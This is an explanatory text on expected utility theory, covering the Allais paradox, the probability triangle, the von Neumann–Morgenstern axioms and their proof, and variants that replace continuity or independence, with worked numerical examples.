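# When preferences over lotteries can be represented by expected utility, and how long an inconsistent cycle must be

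## Lotteries, preferences and what a representation is

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of choice between gambles with known probabilities. In this theory, each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and a person prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The person doesn't have to calculate this average or be aware of any numbers, as long as some set of utilities would reproduce their ranking of the gambles. So when someone states a few preferences between gambles, we can ask whether any set of utilities could account for all of them.

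The following four gambles over three sums of money come from *The Early Debates*, a page on the history of utility theory on the HET Website. They are a scaled-down version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953.

| Gamble | chance of $0 | chance of $100 | chance of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

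Suppose someone prefers A to B and D to C. No utilities for $0, $100 and $500 can account for both preferences, though neither preference looks odd. A is a sure $100, while B carries a small risk of nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so the person may as well choose the one with the bigger prize. Experimenters have found that this is the most common pair of answers to Allais's problem, according to Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990), which uses prizes of $1 million and $5 million.

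### Lotteries and preferences

Outcomes are the possible final results, and no two can occur together. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which means it gives each outcome a probability and the probabilities sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A sure thing such as A is also a lottery, with all its probability on one outcome. The number of outcomes, m, is finite unless stated otherwise.

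Two lotteries p and r can be combined into a mixture, αp + (1−α)r, which gives p with probability α and r otherwise. For instance, if a fair coin decides between playing A and playing C, the result is a 55.5% chance of $100 and a 44.5% chance of nothing. The theory treats this two-stage gamble as the same object as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, so a person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw has to count the suspense among the outcomes. A mixture also gives a prize from one lottery or the other, never from both. HET Website illustrates this with two travel agencies, one offering a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London. If both now hand out London theatre vouchers with probability 0.2, a customer who gets the vouchers gets them instead of the ticket, so the vouchers don't make the London ticket more valuable, even though the two would go well together.

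A person weakly prefers p to q when she finds p at least as good as q. She strictly prefers p to q when she weakly prefers p to q but not q to p, and she is indifferent between them when she weakly prefers each to the other.

A ranking has an expected-utility representation when there is a utility u(z) for each outcome z such that the person weakly prefers p to q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q), where

U(p) = Σ p(z)·u(z), summed over all the outcomes z.

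"Exactly when" means that the lottery the person prefers must have the higher score, lotteries she is indifferent between must have equal scores, and the scores must not rank any lotteries that she does not rank.

With the formula in hand, the four gambles take two lines. Preferring A to B requires u($100) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.89·u($100) + 0.10·u($500), and subtracting 0.89·u($100) from both sides leaves

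0.11·u($100) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.10·u($500).

Preferring D to C requires 0.90·u($0) + 0.10·u($500) > 0.89·u($0) + 0.11·u($100), which reduces to the same inequality with the sign reversed. This contradiction arises whether or not the person likes money, and whatever shape her utilities have.

Such a failure is interesting because the utilities can be chosen freely. The older rule, which Machina traces to Pascal and Fermat, scored a gamble by its expected value in money, and it is easy to refute. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. The game's expected value is infinite, but few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Expected utility can account for this. For someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, Machina puts the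 game's worth at about $9. Expected utility can represent a great deal of caution or recklessness in this way, but no choice of utilities can represent a preference for A over B together with D over C.

### The triangle of lotteries

A diagram that the economist Jacob Marschak introduced in 1950 shows why. With three outcomes, the horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst, here $0, and the vertical axis gives the probability of the best, $500. The probability of $100 is the remainder, so it needs no axis. All lotteries over these outcomes fill a right-angled triangle. The corner at the right angle represents $100 for certain, the far corner on the horizontal axis represents $0 for certain, and the top corner represents $500 for certain. Along the sloping side, the probability of $100 is zero.

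Gamble A is at the right angle of the triangle. B is just inside the triangle, 0.01 to the right of A and 0.10 up. C is on the bottom edge, 0.89 to the right of A, and D is on the sloping side, 0.01 to the right of C and 0.10 up. The four points form a long, thin parallelogram. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight segment between them, nearer to the one with the larger share.

Now draw the lotteries among which an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent. Write x for the probability of $0 and y for that of $500. Lotteries with the same expected utility k satisfy

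x·u($0) + (1 − x − y)·u($100) + y·u($500) = k.

This is the equation of a straight line, and for someone who prefers more money to less its slope is

[u($100) − u($0)] / [u($500) − u($100)].

The slope is how much the chance of $500 must rise, per unit increase in the chance of $0, to keep her indifferent. It does not depend on x, y or k, so the indifference lines are parallel, with better lotteries up and to the left. As Machina notes, the slope of one line therefore determines her ranking of all the lotteries in the triangle.

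The steps from A to B and from C to D both rise ten units for each unit they move to the right. She prefers A and C if her indifference lines are steeper than that, prefers B and D if they are flatter, and is indifferent within each pair if their slope is exactly ten. To prefer A and D, she would need lines that are steep near the right angle and flatter towards the $0 corner. Machina describes such curves as fanning out. They may belong to an orderly ranking, but that ranking has no expected-utility representation.

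### Ordering the lotteries and averaging over outcomes

Suppose a person scores each lottery by its expected dollars, plus 50 points if the lottery rules out $0, and prefers lotteries with higher scores. She gives A a score of 150, B 139, D 50 and C 11. Her scores rank every pair of lotteries consistently, with A above B and D above C. They form an ordinal utility function, which gives higher numbers to the lotteries she prefers but attaches no other meaning to the sizes of the numbers. Squaring all her scores would describe the same preferences, because none of the scores is negative and so squaring preserves their order.

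An expected-utility function must also calculate the score of every lottery by assigning one number to each outcome and averaging those numbers by probability. The two notions are easy to confuse because the score U(p) is ordinal. As HET Website stresses, any increasing transformation of U orders the lotteries as U did. For the outcome utilities u(z), however, the only changes that always preserve the ranking of lotteries are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Suppose $0, $100 and $500 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Then $100 for certain beats a 40% chance of $500 and otherwise nothing, by 0.5 to 0.4. Squaring those two scores gives 0.25 and 0.16, so the certain $100 still wins. But squaring the outcome utilities gives 0, 0.25 and 1, and the gamble then wins by 0.4 to 0.25, although the order of the three outcomes has not changed.

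### Difference vectors

Whether a person prefers p to q depends, under expected utility, only on how the two lotteries differ. Subtract q from p outcome by outcome and the result is the difference vector p − q. A utility function agrees with the strict preference exactly when Σ u(z)·(p(z) − q(z)) > 0. For the two preferences above, in the order $0, $100, $500,

A − B = (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10)

D − C = (0.01, −0.11, 0.10).

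Each vector is the negative of the other, so any utilities that make the first sum positive make the second negative. This is the earlier contradiction in its shortest form. It no longer matters that A is a sure thing and C a long shot, because two comparisons between entirely different lotteries impose the same condition on u whenever their difference vectors point in the same direction.

The entries of a difference vector sum to zero, because the probabilities in p and in q each sum to one. With m outcomes, the first m − 1 entries therefore determine the last, so the vectors lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions. The set of lotteries also has m − 1 dimensions, for the same reason. Heckman and Jagelka (2019), in the lecture slides *Expected Utility Theory*, draw this set as a point for one outcome, a line segment for two and the triangle for three. With three outcomes, all difference vectors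 lie in a plane, however many comparisons someone makes. This restriction on dimension limits how many comparisons the smallest contradiction can need.

### Three things one might test

"Her preferences" can mean a ranking of all lotteries, a ranking with gaps, or a record of a few choices, and the test for whether expected utility can represent them differs in each case.

A complete ranking compares every one of the infinitely many pairs of lotteries, placing one lottery above the other or ranking them equally. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the axioms that such a ranking must satisfy to have an expected-utility representation. Whether real preferences are complete depends partly on what "preference" means. If preference is just choice, preferences are automatically complete provided that people always have to choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*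 points out. If preference is a judgement that one option is better, a person may well have no view about some pairs.

An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked, which is different from being indifferent between them. No single utility function can represent such a ranking in the "exactly when" sense, because any such function assigns a number to every lottery and so ranks every pair. A set of utility functions might represent it, with p ranked above q only when every function in the set ranks p above q.

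An experimenter has only a finite list of choices. In *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, Lim and Strzalecki (2026) treat each choice as a comparison, meaning a strict preference for the lottery chosen over the one refused. The list is consistent with expected utility if some utility function u gives every chosen lottery a strictly higher expected utility than the one refused. If choices were read as weak preferences, every list would be consistent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes the person indifferent between all lotteries.

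A finite list of preferences can formally be treated as a very incomplete ranking, a connection Lim and Strzalecki mention, but the fit is poor. Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged, so one strict preference implies infinitely many others. An incomplete ranking that obeys the axiom must contain all of them, which a finite list cannot do. A pair may also be missing from the list only because nobody asked the person about it, even if she has a firm view.

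A consistent list of preferences usually doesn't determine the utilities. For example, if u($0) = 0 and u($500) = 1, the preference for A over B alone is compatible with any u($100) above 10/11. A full expected-utility ranking does determine the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) observe in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that ranking a smaller set of lotteries is enough, because it determines the rest of the ranking.

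### Cycles, and contradictions without cycles

The most familiar inconsistency in a list of preferences is a strict cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as p over q, q over r and r over p. Its length is the number of preferences in it, here three. Machina cites a 1954 study in which May found such cycles when people compared three potential marriage partners in pairs. Each partner was strong on two of intelligence, looks and wealth and weak on the third. Not even an ordinal utility function can represent a cycle, since p's utility would have to exceed itself. A finite list without a strict cycle always has an ordinal utility function.

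Expected utility can fail much sooner. The list "A over B, D over C" has no cycle, because its two comparisons share no lottery, yet no utility function satisfies both. Each comparison can be satisfied on its own, so the list is a minimal inconsistent set, which Lim and Strzalecki call an anomaly.

A strict cycle is always inconsistent with expected utility, but it is not always minimal, because some of its preferences may be inconsistent without the rest. Suppose someone has a cycle of three preferences: $100 over $0, $0 over a fair coin toss between the two, and the coin toss over $100. The first two already contradict each other under expected utility, because the change in expected utility from $0 to the coin toss is half the change from $0 to $100. The third preference is therefore not needed for the inconsistency. If the three lotteries are instead three different outcomes for certain,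 as with the marriage partners, dropping any one preference makes the other two consistent, so the minimal inconsistent set has three members.

The choices in the Allais list do not directly violate the independence axiom. Let L be a lottery that pays $500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Mixing $100 and L, respectively, with a sure $100 in the proportion 0.11 to 0.89 gives A and B. Mixing them with a sure $0 in the same proportion gives C and D. By independence, the preference for A over B implies a preference for $100 over L, which in turn implies a preference for C over D, contradicting the stated preference for D over C. But the person never compared $100 with L. As Lim and Strzalecki point out, a computer program that checked each axiom against the recorded choices would find no violation. A program that also derived everything the axioms imply would have a continuum of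 possible deductions to make.

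## Checking a full preference relation against the axioms

Nobody can check a complete ranking of lotteries pair by pair, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem reduces the job to checking four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the theory in 1944 but published their proof only in the second edition of their book, in 1947. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, finds that proof rather hard to follow and works instead from a set of axioms from Jensen (1967).

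### The theorem

p ≻ q means that a person strictly prefers p to q, and p ~ q means that she is indifferent between them. The axioms apply to all lotteries p, q and r and to every α strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: she ranks any two lotteries, either one above the other or as indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers p to q and q to r, she weakly prefers p to r.
- Independence: she weakly prefers p to q exactly when she weakly prefers αp + (1−α)r to αq + (1−α)r.
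- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some mixture of p and r is worse than q. Both mixtures must give p and r positive probability.

A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it has an expected-utility representation. The utilities are then unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

One direction is easy. If the utilities exist, every lottery has a score U(p), and since real numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so are the lotteries. For independence, subtract the scores of the two mixtures:

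U(αp + (1−α)r) − U(αq + (1−α)r) = α[U(p) − U(q)].

Mixing p and q with the same lottery r, giving each a weight α between 0 and 1, multiplies the difference U(p) − U(q) by α, so their order does not change. For continuity, suppose U(p) > U(q) > U(r). The score of αp + (1−α)r approaches U(p) as α approaches 1, so it exceeds U(q) for some α below 1. It approaches U(r) as α approaches 0, so it is below U(q) for some α above 0. Therefore, if a ranking violates any axiom even once, no utility function can represent it by expected utility.

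Continuity has the weakest claim to be a principle of good sense. Fishburn calls it "more a concession to our system of real numbers". His earlier book, *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), illustrates what the axiom excludes with a choice between a sure $1 and a gamble on n tosses of a new penny. The gamble pays $2 unless every toss lands heads, in which case you are executed. Someone who prefers the sure $1 however large n is violates continuity. At 100 tosses, the chance of execution is about one in 10³⁰.

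### The proof, worked with four outcomes

The harder direction is to construct the utilities from the axioms. With finitely many outcomes the construction is short, and Denti's (2015) lecture notes, *Expected Utility*, show which axiom each step needs.

Consider a traveller with four possible outcomes, which she ranks in this order: she arrives on time, an hour late, the next morning, or not at all. Call the best outcome b and the worst w, and let M(α) be the mixture αb + (1−α)w, which gets her there on time with probability α and otherwise not at all. (If she were indifferent between b and w, she would be indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility would do.)

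Step 1 uses independence to show that a bigger chance of the best outcome is better. Since b ≻ w, mixing each with w gives M(α) ≻ w for any positive α. M(0.4) is a fair coin toss between M(0.8) and w. By independence, replacing w in that toss with M(0.8) improves it, and the result is M(0.8), so M(0.8) ≻ M(0.4). The same argument works for any α > β, because M(β) is a mixture that gives M(α) with probability β/α and w otherwise.

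*Step 2: she is indifferent between each outcome and exactly one M(α).* Let z be arriving an hour late. By continuity she prefers z to M(α) when α is small enough and M(α) to z when α is large enough, and by step 1 and transitivity she switches only once as α rises. Let s be the switching point. If M(s) ≻ z, then by continuity some mixture of M(s) and w is still better than z. But that mixture is M(α) for some α below s, where she does not yet prefer M(α) to z, which is a contradiction. A similar argument excludes z ≻ M(s). By completeness she is therefore indifferent between M(s) and z, and by step 1 this can't hold at a second value of α.

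Suppose the traveller is indifferent between arriving an hour late and M(0.9), and between arriving the next morning and M(0.4). Those probabilities are the utilities, so arriving on time has utility 1, an hour late 0.9, the next morning 0.4 and not at all 0.

*Step 3: substitute.* This uses independence and transitivity. A train will arrive on time with probability 0.5 and the next morning with probability 0.5. By independence, she is indifferent between this lottery and the one in which M(0.4) replaces "the next morning". The new lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, with a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the best. So the train is level with M(0.7). A coach will arrive an hour late with probability 0.8 and otherwise break down for good, which makes it level with M(0.72), since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In general, replacing the outcomes of p one at a time gives

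p ~ M(Σ p(z)·u(z)).

The weighted average comes out of the substitution. None of the axioms mentions it.

*Step 4.* By step 1, M(0.72) ≻ M(0.7), so by transitivity she prefers the coach. By the same reasoning, she prefers whichever of any two lotteries has the higher expected utility.

Step 3 replaces one lottery with another that is indifferent to it. Jensen's independence axiom covers only strict preference, requiring that p ≻ q imply αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r. Fishburn uses continuity to derive the indifference version, in which p ~ q implies αp + (1−α)r ~ αq + (1−α)r. Suppose that p ~ q and both are better than r, but αq + (1−α)r ≻ αp + (1−α)r. By continuity, some mixture q′ of q and r satisfies αq′ + (1−α)r ~ αp + (1−α)r. But q′ is worse than q and therefore worse than p, so strict independence requires αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq′ + (1−α)r, which is a contradiction. Hausner, who did not assume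 continuity in 1954, took the indifference version as a separate axiom.

If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best or worst one. In that case, Fishburn constructs utilities between two fixed lotteries, repeats this on wider intervals, and shows that the results agree wherever the intervals overlap. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checkable version of the proof, also proves lemmas on monotonicity, indifference and continuity before the theorem.

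### What the ranking leaves open

Let v be any other set of utilities that represents the traveller's ranking. She is indifferent between each outcome z and M(u(z)), so v must give the two the same score:

v(z) = u(z)·v(b) + (1 − u(z))·v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]·u(z) + v(w).

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, which proves that u is unique up to these two operations. Any such v also represents the same preferences, because neither operation changes which of two averages is larger.

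The traveller's utilities could therefore also run from −1 to 1, with 0.8 for arriving an hour late and −0.2 for arriving the next morning. On both scales, the gap from the next morning to an hour late is 1.25 times the gap from not arriving to the next morning. This ratio reflects her indifference between arriving the next morning for certain and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of arriving an hour late and a 5/9 chance of not arriving. Ratios of the utilities themselves change with the scale, so arriving an hour late is not 2.25 times as good as arriving the next morning just because 0.9 is 2.25 times 0.4. Adding up two people's utilities requires a further assumption about how to match their scales.

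The theorem doesn't support reading the gaps as strengths of preference. Fishburn contrasts two ways to find the sum of money midway between $0 and $100. The first is to ask a person for the sum x such that her preference for $100 over x is exactly as strong as her preference for x over $0. The second is to ask which sure sum is as good to her as a coin toss between $0 and $100. She might answer $40 to the first question and $30 to the second without violating any of the four axioms, which are only about preferences between lotteries.

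Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, claim to reconcile the two scales. They suppose that she can also compare the intensity of changes in utility, and that these comparisons satisfy three axioms of Lloyd Shapley's. This means there is a function v such that she finds the change from d to c at least as intense as the change from f to e exactly when v(c) − v(d) ≥ v(e) − v(f). They conclude that differences in u itself measure intensity.

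The proof seems to have a gap in the step from v(u(p)) ordering the lotteries as u does to v(u(p)) being a rescaling of u. Uniqueness up to rescaling holds only among functions that average over outcomes, and Shapley's axioms do not make v(u(p)) one of these. For a counterexample, suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and she judges intensity by differences in squared utility, which satisfies all three axioms. She then finds the change from 0.6 to 1 more intense than the change from 0 to 0.5 (0.64 against 0.25), although the second is the larger gap in u.

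### Mixtures in general

The proof uses very little about lotteries except that one can mix them. Herstein and Milnor took advantage of this in 1953. They defined a mixture set as any collection of objects with an operation that turns two objects x and y and a weight α between 0 and 1 into a third object, αx + (1−α)y. The operation must obey three rules:

1x + 0y = x

αx + (1−α)y = (1−α)y + αx

α[βx + (1−β)y] + (1−α)y = αβx + (1−αβ)y.

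Their theorem also starts from a complete and transitive ranking, but changes the other two axioms. Independence is required only for fair coins and indifferent pairs, so if x ~ y, then ½x + ½z ~ ½y + ½z. Continuity requires that, for any x, y and z, the set of weights α at which αx + (1−α)y is at least as good as z is closed (it contains its limit points), and so is the set at which it is at most as good. A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if some function U represents it and satisfies U(αx + (1−α)y) = αU(x) + (1−α)U(y). U is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Denti derives the usual formula by writing each lottery as a mixture of sure outcomes.

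The fair-coin condition covers only mixtures with weight ½, but together with continuity it can replace independence. Applying it repeatedly extends it to every weight whose denominator is a power of two. For example, if ½x + ½z ~ ½y + ½z, another coin toss with z gives ¼x + ¾z ~ ¼y + ¾z. Continuity must cover the other weights, so it has to be stronger here than in Jensen's system, and Denti warns that the proof is much harder. But this form of continuity refers only to the weights, so it doesn't require defining when two lotteries are close.

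The general theorem also covers objects other than lotteries. Fishburn needs it for "horse lotteries", bets whose prize is itself a lottery that depends on which horse wins. Investment portfolios also form a mixture set if ½x + ½y means holding half of each. But an investor whose preferences over portfolios satisfied the axioms would never rank an equal mix of two portfolios above both of them, because its utility would be the average of theirs. So independence is far less plausible for portfolios, where she holds both halves together, than for lotteries.

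Fishburn derives transitivity instead of assuming it. He keeps the fair-coin condition, defines indifference as the absence of a strict preference either way, and adds two axioms. The first is that if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is indifferent to q. The second is a convexity axiom: if p is better than one of two lotteries and at least as good as the other, then p is better than any mixture of them. Likewise, if p is worse than one and no better than the other, it is worse than any mixture of them, and if p is indifferent to both, it is indifferent to any mixture of them.

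To see how transitivity follows, suppose that p ~ q and q ~ r but p ≻ r, and let n be a fair coin toss between q and r. By convexity, r ~ n and p ≻ n, so a fair coin toss between p and r must be better than n. But p ~ q, so by the fair-coin condition that toss is indifferent to n. This contradiction shows that indifference is transitive, and from there Fishburn derives the transitivity of strict preference.

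### Replacing continuity

Continuity is awkward to check because a violation involves infinitely many mixtures. Two results make this easier when the ranking satisfies the other axioms.

The first is an exercise in Fishburn's 1970 book. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies independence, and real-valued scores can put the lotteries in the same order, then the ranking also satisfies continuity. The scores don't have to be expected utilities.

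To see why, suppose that continuity fails because p ≻ q ≻ r and q is better than every mixture of p and r, however small r's share. For each γ between 0 and 1, compare γp + (1−γ)r with γq + (1−γ)r. The first is better by independence, so there is an interval between their scores. Intervals for different values of γ cannot overlap, because for any γ′ > γ, even γ′q + (1−γ′)r is better than γp + (1−γ)r. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would be a different rational number for every γ. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of γ and only countably many rational numbers. The other way for continuity to fail leads to the same contradiction.

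The second result is geometric and does not require scores. *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2025) replaces continuity with the existence of enough indifferent lotteries. With three outcomes, two different lotteries ranked as indifferent are enough. With four outcomes, the lotteries fill a tetrahedron, and the condition requires three indifferent lotteries that are not on a straight line. With m outcomes, it requires m − 1 indifferent lotteries that span a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space of lotteries. A complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence has an expected-utility representation if and only if it has such a set of indifferent lotteries.

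The argument is easiest to follow in the triangle of lotteries over $0, $100 and $500. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 for certain and a coin toss between $0 and $500. By independence and transitivity, she is indifferent between all the lotteries on the segment that joins these two points. (If two indifferent points are inside the triangle, Bauch shows that the indifference also extends along their line to the edges.)

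Now take indifferent lotteries p and p′ on this line, and any other lottery q. Move from q in the same direction and by the same distance as from p to p′, and call the result q′. The four points form a parallelogram, and so

½p + ½q′ = ½p′ + ½q ~ ½p + ½q.

The equality holds because the diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, and the indifference holds by independence, because p′ ~ p. Applying independence again to remove p from both sides gives q′ ~ q. So every line parallel to the first is also an indifference line. If she prefers one lottery to another, then by independence the lotteries keep getting better for her along the straight line from the worse through the better. The lotteries better than q are therefore all those on one side of q's indifference line, and her preferences have no jumps.

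The two known points are at the right angle and halfway along the sloping side, so the indifference lines have slope 1. The slope formula that Machina used then puts the utility of $100 halfway between those of $0 and $500. This one indifference and her preference for $500 over $0 are enough to determine her ranking of every lottery in the triangle.

Lexicographic rankings, which use a second criterion only to break exact ties on the first, don't have enough indifferent points to satisfy the new axiom. But the axiom can replace continuity only when independence holds. For example, Bauch alters a lexicographic ranking so that all lotteries with a probability of exactly ½ on the first outcome rank equally. These lotteries span a hyperplane, yet the ranking violates all the standard continuity axioms. Exact indifference is easy to read off a formula but much harder to establish by asking people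 questions.

### Cancelling common branches

Mononen, in *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, weakens independence itself. He considers lotteries over sums of money, each with finitely many prizes, and assumes only that people ignore a prize that two similar lotteries share. Take these two lotteries:

| Lottery | 50% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $5 | $40 | $10 |
| Q | $5 | $25 | $30 |

If the $5 becomes $60 in both rows, the preference between P and Q must stay the same. Mononen calls this axiom restricted branch cancellation. It applies only when both lotteries attach the same list of probabilities to their prizes and the shared prize differs from all the other prizes, both before and after the change. It doesn't require the preference to stay the same when the shared branch is removed and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one.

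This condition is much weaker than independence. For example, it holds for someone who squares each probability before averaging utilities, because the shared branch then adds the same amount, 0.25 times the utility of its prize, to both scores. This rule is a simple case of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 alternative to expected utility, in which people weight utilities by transformed probabilities.

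Mononen proves that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies cancellation, and always ranks a larger certain sum of money above a smaller one, has an expected-utility representation if it also meets either of two conditions. The first combines first-order stochastic dominance with a mild continuity axiom. Dominance requires P to be at least as good as Q whenever P is at least as likely as Q to pay any given sum or more. The continuity axiom requires a strict preference to survive if every prize in the better lottery falls slightly and every prize in the worse one rises slightly. The second condition is a stronger form of continuity, in which small changes in prizes and probabilities together cannot cause a jump, and it also implies that the utility function is bounded. The converse of each result also holds.

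The person who squares probabilities fails both conditions. If her utility equals the dollar amount, she scores a lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.6 and $30 with probability 0.4 at 0.36 × 20 + 0.16 × 30 = 12. Replacing the $20 branch with $20.01 at probability 0.3 and $20.02 at probability 0.3 improves the lottery but lowers her score to about 8.40, because the two new branches get a weight of 0.09 each, while the original branch got 0.36.

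The proof uses the same kind of splitting. Mononen begins with lotteries that have 2, 4, 8 or more equally likely prizes. By cancellation, each prize contributes to the score separately, so the score is a sum. Swapping two equally likely prizes doesn't change the lottery, so the same function applies to every prize. A ½ chance of $20 is almost the same as a ¼ chance of $20 and a ¼ chance of $20.01. If small changes cannot cause jumps, a ½ chance of a prize must count exactly twice as much as a ¼ chance of it. Repeating this step makes each prize count in proportion to its probability, and lotteries of this kind can approximate all the others.

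There is some evidence that people cancel. In an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) that Mononen discusses, both lotteries paid $x with the same probability. The first also paid $24 with probability 0.3 and otherwise $18. The second raised the $24 to $29 and cut the $18 by k dollars. The value of k that made people indifferent did not depend on x, which took six values from $19 to $34. Bernheim and Sprenger also found a splitting effect. When a 60% chance of $20 was split into equal chances of $19.50 and $20.50, the sure sum people considered as good as the lottery fell by $0.47 on average, with a standard error of $0.11. Mononen concludes that people who cancel without maximising expected utility must violate the stronger continuity axiom, which economists usually treat as a technicality. But he also cites Birnbaum's 2018 review of experiments in which people violated cancellation,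 so the evidence for this reading is mixed.

Dominance can't be weakened very far without losing the expected utility representation. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) keeps a form of branch cancellation but requires dominance only between lotteries with the same list of probabilities. The result is a "perturbed" expected utility, with an extra term that depends on that list.

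### Checking a rule

A ranking often comes as a rule, such as a formula that scores every lottery. Such a rule is easier to test than the axioms might suggest, because uniqueness leaves only one candidate set of utilities to try.

1. Check that the rule ranks every pair of lotteries, and does so transitively. A rule that gives each lottery a real number always does.
2. Find the best and worst outcomes, and for each outcome the α at which the rule makes it level with M(α). If some outcome has no such α, there is no expected-utility representation. Otherwise these values are the only possible utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.
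3. Compare the rule with expected utility on a few lotteries. A single disagreement is decisive, because no other utilities could do better.
4. If there is no disagreement, try to prove that the rule's score always rises with expected utility.

An investor will end up with $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 or $16,000, and she ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of her final wealth. She raises each amount to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. This doesn't look like expected utility, because an even chance of $1,000 or $16,000 scores 4,000, while the average of the two amounts is 8,500.

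The rule produces a number, so it passes step 1. For step 2, M(α) scores 1,000 × 16^α. This equals 2,000 when α is ¼ and 4,000 when α is ½, so the utilities of the four amounts must be 0, ¼, ½ and 1. For step 3, an even chance of $2,000 or $16,000 scores about 5,657, and an 80% chance of $4,000 with a 20% chance of $16,000 scores about 5,278. Their expected utilities are 0.625 and 0.6, which is the same order. For step 4, note that each amount equals 1,000 × 16^u(z). Raising these to the powers p(z) and multiplying gives

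G(p) = 1,000 × 16^U(p),

which rises with U(p). The rule therefore passes, and it gives the same ranking as a logarithmic utility of wealth.

One could also check independence directly. The geometric mean of αp + (1−α)r is G(p)^α × G(r)^(1−α), so mixing two lotteries with r raises both scores to the power α and multiplies them by G(r)^(1−α), which keeps them in the same order. Continuity then follows from Fishburn's exercise. But the argument needs G(r)^(1−α) to be positive. If one of the outcomes left the investor with nothing, every lottery that could produce it would score zero, and in step 2 no value of α would give M(α) the same score as $2,000.

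## Finding out why a preference relation has no expected utility

An investor who ranks lotteries by their geometric mean violates two axioms once $0 is a possible outcome, because any chance of $0 makes the geometric mean zero. She violates continuity because she ranks every mixture of $16,000 and $0 below $2,000. She violates independence because she prefers $16,000 to $1,000 but is indifferent between a coin toss for $16,000 or $0 and a coin toss for $1,000 or $0. Her preferences can still be represented by a number for each lottery, its geometric mean.

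Some complete and transitive rankings of lotteries can't be represented by real-valued scores at all. The exercise from Fishburn's 1970 book shows that, with finitely many outcomes, a ranking that satisfies independence and has real-valued scores also satisfies continuity, and so has an expected-utility representation. A ranking without such a representation therefore either violates independence, or satisfies it but has no real-valued scores.

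### A ranking that no numbers fit

Suppose a lottery can end in three ways for a person: she dies, nothing happens, or she wins a prize. Of any two lotteries, she prefers the one with the lower chance of death. If those chances are equal, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the prize. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive.

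It also satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with a third, so that each keeps a weight of α, multiplies both the difference in their chances of death and the difference in their chances of the prize by α. Neither difference changes sign, so the ranking stays the same.

Continuity fails for someone who prefers a prize to nothing happening, and nothing happening to death, but ranks every mixture of the prize and death below nothing happening because it carries some risk of death. Fishburn reports the common objection that people willingly take small risks when they cross a street or drive a car. Someone with these preferences would not cross a street to collect the prize if staying put were any safer.

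It follows from Fishburn's exercise that no real-valued scores exist. A direct proof shows where the numbers run out. Suppose there were such scores.

1. For each chance of death d below 1, let L(d) be the lottery in which she dies with probability d and otherwise nothing happens. Let H(d) be the lottery in which she dies with probability d and otherwise wins the prize. She prefers H(d), so there is an interval between the scores of L(d) and H(d).
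2. Take any higher chance of death, e. She prefers even L(d) to H(e), because it is safer. The interval for d therefore lies entirely above the interval for e.
3. As in the proof of Fishburn's exercise, each interval contains a rational number, and a different one for each d because the intervals don't overlap.
4. The rational numbers can be put in a list, for example by taking fractions in order of numerator plus denominator. The numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, because for any list of decimals there is a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. So there are too few rational numbers to go round.

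The proof requires the chance of death to vary continuously. If it can only be a whole number of thousandths, then utilities of −2,000 for death, 0 for nothing and 1 for the prize reproduce her ranking exactly. Each extra thousandth of risk lowers expected utility by 2, and the prize can add at most 1. Any finite list of choices contains only finitely many chances of death, so a low enough utility for death will always fit the list, and no finite list can show that someone follows this rule. *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?* (Roberts, 1970) notes that a complete ranking and a utility function are equivalent when the number of alternatives is finite, "as it is in all practical examples".

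### When real numbers are enough

Fishburn proves that a complete and transitive ranking has real-valued scores if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a finite or infinite list of lotteries z₁, z₂, z₃, … such that whenever p ≻ q, some lottery on the list is no better than p and no worse than q.

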